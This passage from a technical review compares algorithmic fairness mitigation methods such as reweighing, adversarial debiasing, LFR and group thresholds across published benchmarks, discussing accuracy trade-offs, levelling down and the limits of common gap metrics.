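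On every task, the curve from this single model matched or dominated all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds could therefore achieve any Pareto-optimal trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates that the other methods reached. In the main experiment, which covered four racial groups and five tasks, the best model always used boosted trees, but on three tasks it combined them with a fairness method. Fairness training may thus have produced slightly better scores, even though its own decisions were not the best that could be made from those scores.

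Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting thresholds gives close to the best possible accuracy under equalized odds. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of census data, which helps explain the result.

### Limits of the threshold baseline

Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing or adversarial debiasing. Their result is still informative about reweighing, because the weights shift a logistic regression that takes group membership as an input in much the same way as a separate threshold for each group would. For adversarial debiasing, their result is a prediction that still needs testing. They measured only differences in error rates and used only tabular data. The confidence intervals were wide on the smaller medical survey. Other researchers have also constructed cases in which postprocessing is not optimal.

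The main practical limit is that each person's group must be known when the decision is made, which Defrance and colleagues note is often infeasible. A study should therefore report which methods need group membership only during training and which need it for every decision. If a lender is not allowed to use group membership, a method that falls below the threshold curve could still be its best option. The curve then shows how much accuracy the lender loses because of the restriction.

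Work since 2025 has mostly extended thresholds instead of replacing them. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) choose a target point on or under each group's ROC curve, then adjust the model's decisions to reach it. On COMPAS and census income data, their method approximately met statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. Predictive parity requires that the same share of selected people in each group have the predicted outcome. When outcome rates differ between the groups, no classifier that selects anyone can meet all three conditions exactly, so the method allows small differences. However, Jiang and Dobriban found that estimating thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, and a small sample may leave no thresholds that meet all the conditions.

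Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, say that ordinary postprocessing often loses considerable accuracy compared with in-processing. Their method trains a model's internal features so that later changes of threshold reduce accuracy less. In their experiments, it consistently beat the postprocessing baseline and was competitive with in-processing, and it doesn't need retraining for each new fairness level.

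Sakata and Fukuchi's result does not refute Cruz and Hardt. Sakata and Fukuchi aim at equal selection rates instead of equal error rates, and their final step still sets a threshold for each group. The two studies disagree mainly about whether ordinary training already produces scores good enough for that step. An experimenter can check this by applying thresholds to the most accurate model available, as Cruz and Hardt did, and not just to a convenient baseline.

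### Whether a good test result will hold in use

Random splits test a method on people from the same population as the training data, but the population can change once the method is in use. Suppose the lender in the original loan example sets thresholds that approve 500 people in each group. If 100 of the unprivileged group's middle scorers later become low scorers, the same thresholds approve only 400 people in that group, and SPD goes from zero to −0.10.

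*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to search for such failures before a model goes into use. The method first infers a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, from a dataset. The data often don't determine the direction of some arrows. For the Adult dataset, one algorithm could not determine whether gender influences occupation or the reverse, and with two such uncertain arrows, up to four graphs were possible. The search generates artificial datasets from different graphs, applies the same fairness practice to each and looks for a pair on which the results differ by more than a set amount. If it finds none, it alters the graph slightly and tries again.

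In one version of Adult, leaving out features such as hours worked and marital status increased EOD bias by 0.15. In another version that fitted the original data equally well, leaving out features reduced the bias every time. Monjezi and colleagues also tested two postprocessing methods, including the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, and found that neither was robust in most cases. Because the search looks for failures, it shows that they can happen but not how often. The study tested no other bias mitigation methods, so it does not show whether reweighing, adversarial debiasing or LFR would be more robust.

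A simpler check is to train on older data and test on newer data. Cruz and Hardt did this with the medical survey, training on records from 2015 and early 2016 and testing on a later 2016 panel.

A method can also fail because the institution using it has made a wrong assumption about the groups. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which students will complete their programme, so that advisers can contact those at risk. They had 168,550 student records from an Ontario college but could not alter the college's commercial system, so they built a replica and applied six postprocessing methods to the replica's predictions. "Fairness theatre" is their term for fairness measures that improve on a dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

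One method almost closed the gap between men and women in true positive rates (the share of successful students whom the model predicted to succeed) by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. EOD alone would have shown an improvement, even though advisers would not have contacted any of the students wrongly predicted to succeed.

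Two other methods required one group to be designated as unprivileged, and McConvey and colleagues' implementations used the smallest group. This made international students the unprivileged group, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the difference from 16 to 20 percentage points, while the other widened it to 21.

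McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as unprivileged. The second method now narrowed the difference to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students. The first method changed no predictions, because other parts of their adapted code also assumed that the unprivileged group was a minority. For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success rate, so testing only those two attributes would not have revealed the mistake.

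## What the comparisons found about accuracy and the three gaps

When IBM released AIF360 in 2018, Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine of its methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They randomly split each dataset 25 times into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test data, and combined most methods with both a logistic regression and a random forest. Reweighing and optimized preprocessing, which edits people's features and labels, narrowed the gaps considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, a postprocessing method that changes the least certain decisions in favour of the unprivileged group, also narrowed the gaps but reduced accuracy much more.

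Bellamy and colleagues recommended reweighing or optimized preprocessing to anyone who can change the data. They did not single out adversarial debiasing or LFR. Adversarial debiasing used a differently prepared version of the data, so its baseline model had different gaps. The gaps varied far more between splits than accuracy did, especially on German Credit. On COMPAS, the improvements were mixed, though reweighing still did well.

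Bellamy and colleagues measured accuracy as balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and chose each cut-off to maximise it. On Adult, where about a quarter of people have high incomes, balanced accuracy gives each high earner about three times the weight of each low earner, so the best cut-off for a score that matches the true probabilities is about 0.25 instead of 0.5. A model with the lower cut-off selects many more people, so its gaps are not comparable with those from studies that use 0.5.

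### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

The 2022 study by Chen and colleagues is much larger. It covers 12 methods, three of them in two or three versions with different target measures, for a total of 17 entries. The eight tasks come from five datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with two protected attributes each; a Portuguese bank's marketing records, with age; and a survey of medical spending, with race. Chen and colleagues trained seven kinds of model (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks) on each task, which makes 56 combinations, and repeated each combination 50 times with a new random split. The table gives each entry's mean rank over the 56 combinations, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

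| Measure | Reweighing | Adversarial debiasing | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Balanced accuracy | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| SPD | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| AOD | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| EOD | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Difference in error rates | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Reweighing did fairly well on every measure. It significantly lowered performance in 27% of scenarios (combinations of task, model and performance measure), the smallest share of any method. Chen and colleagues suggest that it preserves performance because it adds no noise to the features or labels, which it leaves unchanged. LFR significantly improved fairness in 71% of scenarios, more than any other method, but it reduced performance with a large effect in 89%, compared with 10% for reweighing. Adversarial debiasing kept accuracy high but was not among the seven methods that improved fairness in more than half of the scenarios.

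In this study, a "large effect" is a change of at least 0.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs. In a 2023 benchmark, Han and colleagues measured a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.34 percentage points for an ordinary network on Adult. If the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' models varied as little, a loss of 0.3 points would count as large. The 89% therefore shows that LFR lowered performance reliably, but it doesn't measure the size of the losses.

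LFR's high ranks on the three gaps also call for caution, because all three gaps are zero for a model that gives everyone the same decision. Such a model has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and its error rates can differ greatly between groups. On Adult, for example, rejecting everyone misclassifies 31% of men and 11% of women. LFR's combination of ranks fits this pattern but does not prove that its models gave everyone the same decision. Anyone considering LFR for its small gaps should check its selection rates first.

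The 2018 and 2022 studies seem to disagree about reject option classification, probably because their baseline models used different cut-offs. In the 2022 study, two versions of the method rank second and third at preserving balanced accuracy. Bellamy and colleagues compared each method with a baseline model whose cut-off already maximised balanced accuracy, so changing its decisions could hardly improve that measure. Chen and colleagues' ordinary models used default settings, which normally put the cut-off at 0.5 and, on Adult, leave plenty of room for balanced accuracy to rise. The version that ranks second on balanced accuracy ranks only eleventh on plain accuracy.

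### Reweighing is dependable but seldom the best

Chen and colleagues also compared each result with Fairea's baseline of randomly replaced predictions. Reweighing had the best record of all 17 methods. It improved both accuracy and fairness in 27% of cases ("win-win") and lost some accuracy but beat the baseline in another 50% ("good"). It made both worse in 12% of cases, compared with 25% across all methods and 68% for one version of calibrated equalized odds, a postprocessing method. "Accuracy" here refers to each of five performance measures, including plain accuracy.

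A method that rarely fails may not be the best choice for a particular task. Chen and colleagues counted how often each method achieved the best trade-off, allowing ties. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together, did so most often, but in only 30% of scenarios. The results for the three methods depend heavily on the task.

| Task | Reweighing best | Adversarial debiasing best | LFR best |
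|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Adult, race | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 13% | 63% | 8% |
| German Credit, sex | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| German Credit, age | 28% | 0% | 34% |
| Bank marketing, age | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| Medical survey, race | 9% | 28% | 0% |
| All tasks | 13% | 16% | 10% |

Adversarial debiasing was often the best method for race and never for age. Its average rank on the gaps was poor, but it had some strong results, especially on COMPAS with race, where it was one of the best options. LFR's successes came almost entirely from German Credit, the smallest dataset.

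Overall, the methods did best on COMPAS and worst on the bank data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to imbalance: 54.5% of the people in COMPAS have the more common label, compared with 87.3% in the bank data. Part of the difference probably comes from Fairea itself. An ordinary network is about 67% accurate on COMPAS, so replacing all its predictions with the majority class lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points. On a version of the bank data, an ordinary network reaches 91%, and the same replacement lowers accuracy by only three or four points. A fairness method that closed the gap but lowered accuracy by five points would therefore fall below the baseline on the bank data but count as a good trade-off on COMPAS.

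The choice of model and measures matters too. With logistic regression, 39% of all cases were good trade-offs, compared with 27% for random forests. When Chen and colleagues paired SPD with balanced accuracy, 59% of cases were good or win-win, compared with 42% when they paired AOD with plain accuracy.

### Why the three gaps usually move together

Across the 938 combinations of method, task and model, a method that narrowed one of the three gaps usually narrowed the others. The correlation between the changes was 0.91 for AOD and EOD, 0.87 for SPD and AOD, and 0.69 for SPD and EOD. Changes in AOD and EOD are bound to be closely correlated because EOD is the difference in true positive rates, which makes up half of AOD.

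SPD is related to the other two through the selection rate, which depends on a group's true and false positive rates. Let p̄ be the mean of the two groups' repayment rates in the loan example, and let Δ stand for the unprivileged group's figure minus the privileged group's. Then

SPD = p̄ × ΔTPR + (1 − p̄) × ΔFPR + Δp × (mean TPR − mean FPR)

For the lender, p̄ is 0.5, so the first two terms add up to AOD, which is −0.33. The last term is −0.24 × 0.28 = −0.07, so the total SPD is −0.40, as before. Narrowing the differences in true and false positive rates therefore also narrows SPD, unless the last term changes. That term depends on how much the groups' repayment rates differ and how well the model separates repayers from defaulters.

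The formula also suggests why SPD and EOD are less closely linked. For men and women in Adult, p̄ is only 0.21, so the difference in true positive rates has about a quarter of the weight of the difference in false positive rates. A method can therefore change EOD a lot while barely changing SPD. SPD and EOD had a significant positive correlation in only 34 of the 56 combinations of task and model, compared with all 56 for AOD and EOD.

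Changes in the difference in error rates, however, had weak negative correlations with changes in the three gaps, between −0.15 and −0.26. A higher true positive rate lowers a group's error rate, and a higher false positive rate raises it, so differences in these two rates that add up in SPD can cancel out in the error rates. In the loan example, both groups have an error rate of 0.32, so the difference is zero although the three gaps are large. If the lender rejected everyone, the three gaps would fall to zero, but the error rates would be 0.62 in the privileged group and 0.38 in the unprivileged group. Fairness methods improved the difference in error rates in only 24% of cases, compared with 59% for SPD, 52% for EOD and 50% for AOD.

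The three gaps are highly correlated but not interchangeable. When reject option classification was set to reduce SPD, it worsened both SPD and accuracy in 1.3% of cases, and both AOD and accuracy in 22.6%. When it was set to reduce AOD, the figures were 32.0% for SPD and 17.3% for AOD.

Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, propose replacing the largest difference between groups with a measure of inequality such as the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. The Gini index takes all groups into account, not just the two furthest apart, and depends on the ratios between their rates. The lender's original selection rates of 0.90 and 0.50 have a Gini index of 0.14. When the stricter cut-off lowers them to 0.50 and 0.10, the index rises to 0.33 because the privileged group is now five times as likely to get a loan. SPD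 stays at −0.40, so a ranking based on it would miss this change.

### The accuracy cost depends on the target gap

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) tested 13 methods in 18 versions on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, including adversarial debiasing and a resampling form of reweighing, but not LFR. According to the study, methods lose more accuracy when the gap they aim to close is large in the ordinary model. On Adult, an ordinary logistic regression had very unequal selection rates but fairly equal error rates. Methods that aimed at selection rates, including reweighing, therefore lost much more accuracy than those that aimed at equalized odds, including adversarial debiasing. On COMPAS and German Credit, where the ordinary model's gaps were more similar, the two kinds of method lost similar amounts of accuracy.

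This seems to contradict the finding that reweighing reduces accuracy least, but the studies use different standards of comparison. Chen and colleagues ranked reweighing over eight tasks, against several methods that lost a lot of accuracy on most of them. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, reweighing was never the best of their 17 methods, while adversarial debiasing was best in 15% of scenarios. The two studies therefore agree more closely on Adult than their main findings suggest. Resampling may also have reduced accuracy somewhat.

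Every method in the 2021 study narrowed the gap it targeted, but the effects on other gaps were often unpredictable. Postprocessing methods were on average 2% to 5% less accurate than preprocessing and in-processing methods with the same target. Cruz and Hardt argue that such studies hold postprocessing to a stricter standard, which may explain part of this difference.

On Adult, the study also combined the preprocessing methods with logistic regression, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. Accuracy and fairness varied noticeably with the learner, whereas postprocessing gave similar results with all five. A good result for reweighing with logistic regression therefore does not guarantee a good result with a random forest.

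Errors in the training data affected the methods differently. The researchers swapped, distorted or deleted values in COMPAS for 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of others, then trained the methods on the damaged data. Most preprocessing and in-processing methods lost 5% to 10% in accuracy. Reweighing lost only 2% to 4%, though it had already lost more accuracy than most on the clean data. Methods that aim at equal selection rates typically stayed within 5% of their earlier fairness scores, while the scores of those that aim at equal error rates, including adversarial debiasing, fell by 8% to 20%. This makes sense because equalizing error rates requires knowing which predictions are wrong, and that is hard to determine from damaged data. An organisation with poor records for one group therefore has reason to be wary of adversarial debiasing.

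Reweighing was also among the fastest methods, and its running time grew slowly with the number of records and features. Speed matters little for a small dataset like German Credit, but on larger ones it makes repeated splits and tests with several learners practical.

### Unstable training and unsteady datasets

Adversarial debiasing had mixed results in these studies. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, it narrowed the gap it targeted on all three datasets. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it ranked thirteenth of 17 on AOD, although AIF360's version targets equalized odds. Tuning is one possible cause, since Chen and colleagues don't describe searching for good settings for any fairness method.

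The *Fair Fairness Benchmark* by Han and colleagues shows that trying many settings does not solve the problem by itself. It contains 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of tables and images, plus a test on text, and compares only in-processing methods. Han and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted accuracy against fairness. Most methods produced a recognisable trade-off curve, and a higher strength generally meant a smaller gap, but the results for adversarial debiasing were scattered without a consistent pattern.

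Han and colleagues' version of adversarial debiasing differs from that of Zhang and colleagues in that it has no projection step and uses gradient reversal, which Han and colleagues chose because it is more stable. AIF360's code is therefore not the only source of the instability. Fairness results were most stable during training with the method of Madras and colleagues, in which the adversary receives an internal representation instead of the final prediction. Han and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate in steps and stopping training once the rate fell below 0.00001 worked well.

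A penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) gave the best trade-offs overall. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, including nonlinear dependence. Like an adversary, the penalty discourages predictions that reveal the group, but it is a fixed formula rather than a second model that changes during training, which may explain why it is easier to control. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images. The benchmark does not include reweighing or LFR, so it gives no direct evidence on whether HSIC would beat them.

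Han and colleagues also checked whether each dataset has a reliable gap by training an ordinary model ten times with different splits and random starting weights. The table shows the mean absolute SPD and its standard deviation, in percentage points, for some of the datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | Absolute SPD |
|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
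| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Bank marketing, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 |
| 2018 census survey, income by sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| 2018 census survey, employment by sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| KDD Census, income by race | 1.4 ± 1.2 |

<br>

The gap on Adult hardly varies, so a method that halves it has clearly had an effect. On German Credit the standard deviation is about half the gap or more, and in the last two rows a fairness method has little gap to remove. Three of Chen and colleagues' eight tasks come from German Credit and the bank data. LFR's best results are on German Credit, where the gap is one of the least reliable.

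Papers also prepare the data differently, which affects the accuracy they report. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for Adult in earlier papers differ by up to 0.17, more than ten times the accuracy lost to adversarial debiasing in the original experiment. Comparing a method's accuracy in one paper with another method's accuracy in a different paper is therefore close to meaningless.

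### Newer preprocessing methods

Much of the recent work on tabular data tries to improve on reweighing. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, propose correlation tuning, which changes the recorded protected attribute of some people in the training data. The basic version randomly picks privileged people with the favourable label and records them as unprivileged until group and label no longer correlate.

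In the loan example, it would relabel 240 of the 620 repayers in the privileged group as unprivileged. The privileged group would then have 380 repayers and 380 defaulters, and the unprivileged group 620 of each, so both would have a repayment rate of 50%, as they do after reweighing. Other features can still reveal the group, so a second version searches for the correlation between group and repayment that best balances accuracy and fairness, instead of always aiming for zero.

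Xiao and colleagues tested correlation tuning on ten tasks with six kinds of model. For single protected attributes, it reduced SPD by 46.9%, AOD by 58.1% and EOD by 51.0% on average. It beat a trade-off baseline in 79.9% of cases, three percentage points more than the best of five rival methods. Reweighing's 77% in the 2022 study came from different tasks and models, so the two figures don't show which method is better. Xiao and colleagues also invented correlation tuning, and an independent comparison might be less favourable.

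*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared three ways to weight training examples: an evolutionary search, a fixed formula and equal weights. It scored each by hypervolume, the area that a method's trade-off curve covers on a chart of accuracy against fairness. The evolved weights' advantage depended on the measures used, and they won on the most datasets when the measures were plain accuracy and statistical parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. Reweighing also aims for equal selection rates, so a search can improve on a fixed formula even on the measure the formula targets, though it requires more computing.

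### What tuning alone achieves on images

Researchers often tune ordinary models less carefully than the fairness methods they compare them with. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) searched for good settings for every method, including the ordinary model, separately on each of seven image datasets. The search took more than 10,000 hours on fast graphics processors. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model.

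The optimizer, its learning rate and the pretrained weights affected accuracy and fairness the most. Model depth, batch size and weight decay, which discourages large weights, mattered less. The best optimizer varied by dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent doing better on celebrity faces and Adam on skin conditions. A benchmark that fixes one optimizer for all methods and datasets can therefore favour the methods that suit that optimizer.

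The study covers resampling and the adversarially learned representations of Madras and colleagues, which are related to the three methods compared here, but it does not include those three. The table shows results for three datasets. The first number in each cell is accuracy, or AUC for the skin lesion dataset, and the second is a statistical parity score, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Wavy hair, by gender (CelebA) | Gender, by race (UTKFace) | Malignant lesion, by age (HAM10000) |
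|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary model | 86.6 / 67.2 | 92.8 / 94.6 | 88.4 / 81.5 |
| Random image changes | 86.7 / 67.4 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 89.1 / 84.7 |
| Resampling | 86.4 / 67.4 | 92.7 / 95.3 | 87.8 / 85.1 |
| Adversarial codes | 86.6 / 66.9 | 93.2 / 95.4 | 86.7 / 91.0 |
| Penalty on the gap | 85.6 / 75.9 | 92.5 / 95.3 | 85.0 / 96.7 |

Random changes to the training images, such as rotations and shifts in colour, improved both numbers on all three datasets, although this technique was not designed to improve fairness. Resampling and adversarial codes made little difference on the two face datasets. On the skin lesion dataset they improved parity but lowered AUC, and the direct penalty did both to a greater extent.

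The conclusion that tuning rivals fairness methods depends on how Tan and colleagues chose the models. They looked for models that kept accuracy high in both groups and narrowed the difference in accuracy between them. This is the same as the difference in error rates, which fairness methods rarely improved in the 2022 study either. Tuning alone did much less to equalize selection rates. One penalty method raised the parity score on CelebA from 67.2 to 93.1, far higher than the ordinary model ever reached, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%.

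Results on the validation data also predicted results on the test data poorly. Tan and colleagues classified each chosen model by how it changed both groups' accuracy compared with the ordinary model. With adversarial codes, the classification was the same on the validation and test data for only three of the seven datasets, and with the penalty on the gap, for only two. Random image changes were the only technique for which it was the same on all seven.

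Larger models do not reliably narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Tan and colleagues tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images, without training them for the tasks. From the smallest to the largest version of LLaVA-1.6, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, but the accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points, though the middle-sized version had the smallest gap, at 2.1. Switching to another model family usually changed the gap more than choosing a larger model from the same family.

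## Which people gain and lose when the gaps close

The three gaps are differences between groups, so one cannot tell from a smaller gap whose treatment changed. The lender in the loan example approves 90% of the privileged group and 50% of the unprivileged group. It could bring its statistical parity difference (SPD) to zero by approving fewer people in the privileged group, more in the unprivileged group, or fewer in both. In the table, the lender always approves the highest scorers in each group first.

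| | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | Loans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1,400 | 0.68 |
| Lower the privileged group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.68 |
| Raise the unprivileged group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,800 | 0.56 |
| Lower both groups | 0.10 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.56 |

Raising the unprivileged group's approval rate means lending to 400 low scorers, of whom 320 would default. Lowering both groups' rates takes loans away from 1,200 people and gives no one a new loan. Closing a gap without benefiting the worse-off group is usually called levelling down. Lowering only the privileged group's rate fits that description, and lowering both rates is the extreme form.

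Real methods differ in the same way. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tuned several methods to similar accuracy and nearly equal selection rates. The table shows the share of each group that received the favourable label, followed by accuracy.

| Method | Adult: men / women | Accuracy | COMPAS: white / Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.9% / 8.8% | 84.5% | 74.3% / 39.7% | 73.9% |
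| Reject option classification | 9.3% / 8.8% | 82.3% | 41.9% / 39.7% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% / 14.1% | 83.2% | 60.8% / 56.7% | 73.1% |
| LFR | 17.4% / 17.9% | 81.7% | 54.5% / 60.3% | 70.0% |

On the Adult dataset, reject option classification closed the gap solely by lowering men's selection rate, while learned fair representations (LFR) doubled women's. Statistical parity difference is close to zero for both, but LFR gave the favourable label to almost twice as many people, so an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not treat the two models as interchangeable.

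### What eight methods did to each group

Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked each group separately. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, which combine five datasets with four kinds of model, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives averages over the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute.

| | Ordinary model | Reweighing | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged | 0.489 | 0.446 (−0.043) | 0.462 (−0.026) |
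| Selection rate, unprivileged | 0.348 | 0.385 (+0.036) | 0.354 (+0.006) |
| True positive rate, privileged | 0.704 | 0.646 (−0.058) | 0.654 (−0.049) |
| True positive rate, unprivileged | 0.605 | 0.661 (+0.055) | 0.649 (+0.043) |
| False positive rate, privileged | 0.334 | 0.291 (−0.043) | 0.334 (0.000) |
| False positive rate, unprivileged | 0.229 | 0.267 (+0.038) | 0.235 (+0.006) |

Reweighing more than halved the average difference in selection rates, from 0.141 to 0.061. It also pushed the unprivileged group's true positive rate slightly above the privileged group's, as it did in the loan example. Adversarial debiasing almost equalised the average true positive rates but left the average difference in false positive rates at about 0.10, and equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups.

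Under all eight methods, the privileged group generally lost and the unprivileged group generally gained. Reweighing was the more predictable of the two methods in the table. It significantly lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 22 of the 32 tasks and never raised it, and it raised the unprivileged group's rate in 21 tasks and never lowered it. Adversarial debiasing raised the unprivileged group's rate in 16 tasks but lowered it in four. The privileged group also tended to lose more when the three gaps shrank more.

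The gains and losses do not cancel, although Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. With 1,000 people in each group, reweighing would produce a net loss of 43 favourable decisions in the privileged group and a net gain of 36 in the unprivileged group. Adversarial debiasing would produce a net loss of 26 and a net gain of 6. Adult contains about two men for every woman, so even equal and opposite changes in the two groups' rates would reduce the total number of favourable decisions.

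Some of the gains are also debatable. Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because more people receive the favourable decision. That is reasonable for a defendant who goes free, but a borrower who cannot repay a loan may end up worse off than one the lender rejected.

The remaining 12 tasks combine two protected attributes, such as sex and race, to form four groups. Reweighing raised the selection rate of the least favoured group in six of these tasks and lowered it in none. Adversarial debiasing raised it in four and lowered it in three, so developers who use it should check the combined groups especially carefully.

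### Levelling down

Earlier studies of image and language tasks found that fairness methods mostly harmed the better-off group without helping the worse-off one, or harmed both. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly, including the fairness constraint, but fail to do the same on new images. In the tabular tasks, the average training error was 9%, and the methods changed the groups' selection rates in the same directions on training and test data. These findings are consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

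Tan and colleagues designed their image benchmark to account for levelling down. A model achieves "fairness without harm" if no group has a higher error rate than under the tuned ordinary model. Among the models a method produces, they look first for one that improves accuracy for both groups, then for one that helps the worse-off group at the other's expense, and finally for one that harms both.

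Results on images and tables may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Tan and colleagues measure each group's accuracy, while Chen and colleagues measure selection rates and error rates. A method can select more people from a group and still make more mistakes about that group.

Levelling down in accuracy occurs on tabular data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested five options, including an ordinary model and reweighing, on four US census tasks. Group-specific thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively.

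Equalized odds causes this loss because the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how well the model can perform for every other group. The limit can be severe when there are many racial groups. Only 1.7% of the cases in which thresholds narrowed a gap stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Thresholds that tolerate small differences between groups, like those of Cruz and Hardt, would avoid some of this loss.

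Chen and colleagues tested a related equalized-odds method with two groups per task and found that it raised the unprivileged group's selection rate by 0.044 on average. The same approach can therefore look like redistribution in one study and levelling down in another.

Tomar also checked whether closing a gap by race or sex alone made things worse for groups defined by both. It did in 94.2% of cases with thresholds, and in 36.2% and 29.6% of cases with the two methods that change the training data, one of which was reweighing. The same pattern appeared in 55.0% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sampled records. These tests therefore show no sign that reweighing hid more harm to these groups than chance would.

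Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw these ads. The settlement's targets did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

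### Treating only the unprivileged group

To avoid losses for the privileged group, a developer could keep the ordinary model's decisions for that group and apply a fairness method only to the other group. Chen and colleagues tried this with MirrorFair, a recent method that trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with altered protected attributes, then combines their predictions.

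Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The unprivileged group's results were almost always the same, and accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 tasks. But SPD was worse in 16 tasks and better in only one, the equal opportunity difference (EOD) was worse in seven, and the average odds difference (AOD) was worse in 12. Chen and colleagues see this as a flaw in the metrics, which don't count sparing one group a loss as a benefit. A critic could reply that the gaps matter in themselves, especially when groups compete for the same jobs or loans.

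The approach also requires making more favourable decisions. It raised the overall selection rate by 0.033 over the ordinary model, compared with 0.023 for the full method. The difference is small, but a college with a fixed number of places could not offer any extra ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the unprivileged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the privileged group's. This improved SPD in 19 tasks but was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24, much like the third row of the loan table.

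### How many people a method selects

A group's average can also hide large changes among its members. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) applied seven methods to a neural network on five datasets and examined both how many people were selected and how people were ranked. The study used default settings without tuning and did not test reweighing.

On Adult, 23.9% of people have the favourable label, but LFR selected only 0.5%. Its SPD was −0.005 and its reported EOD was 0. Its accuracy was 0.766, compared with 0.806 for the ordinary model and 0.761 for rejecting everyone. A table with only LFR's SPD, EOD and accuracy would make it look like a success. On the Dutch census data, LFR selected everyone.

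The paper's other EOD figures call for some caution. It lists an EOD of −0.315 for LFR on the Dutch data, but LFR selected everyone there, so the EOD must be zero. On Adult, LFR selected at most about 2% of the high earners, so an EOD near zero is correct.

The other methods also changed the number of favourable decisions on Adult. Adversarial debiasing selected 16.1% of people and reject option classification 39.3%, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model. Goethals and colleagues therefore argue that it is misleading to compare accuracy and gaps at these different rates. They recommend comparing how well each method's scores rank people and setting thresholds afterwards, because an organisation usually knows roughly how many people it can select.

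### Who moves up or down within a group

To measure how far a method reorders people, Goethals and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings by looking at every pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an ordinary model ranks four applicants A, B, C, D and a fairness method ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

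| Kendall's tau with the ordinary model | Everyone | Unprivileged group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR, Adult | 0.318 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| LFR, COMPAS | 0.408 | 0.153 | 0.534 |
| Adversarial debiasing, Adult | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Adversarial debiasing, COMPAS | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.946 |

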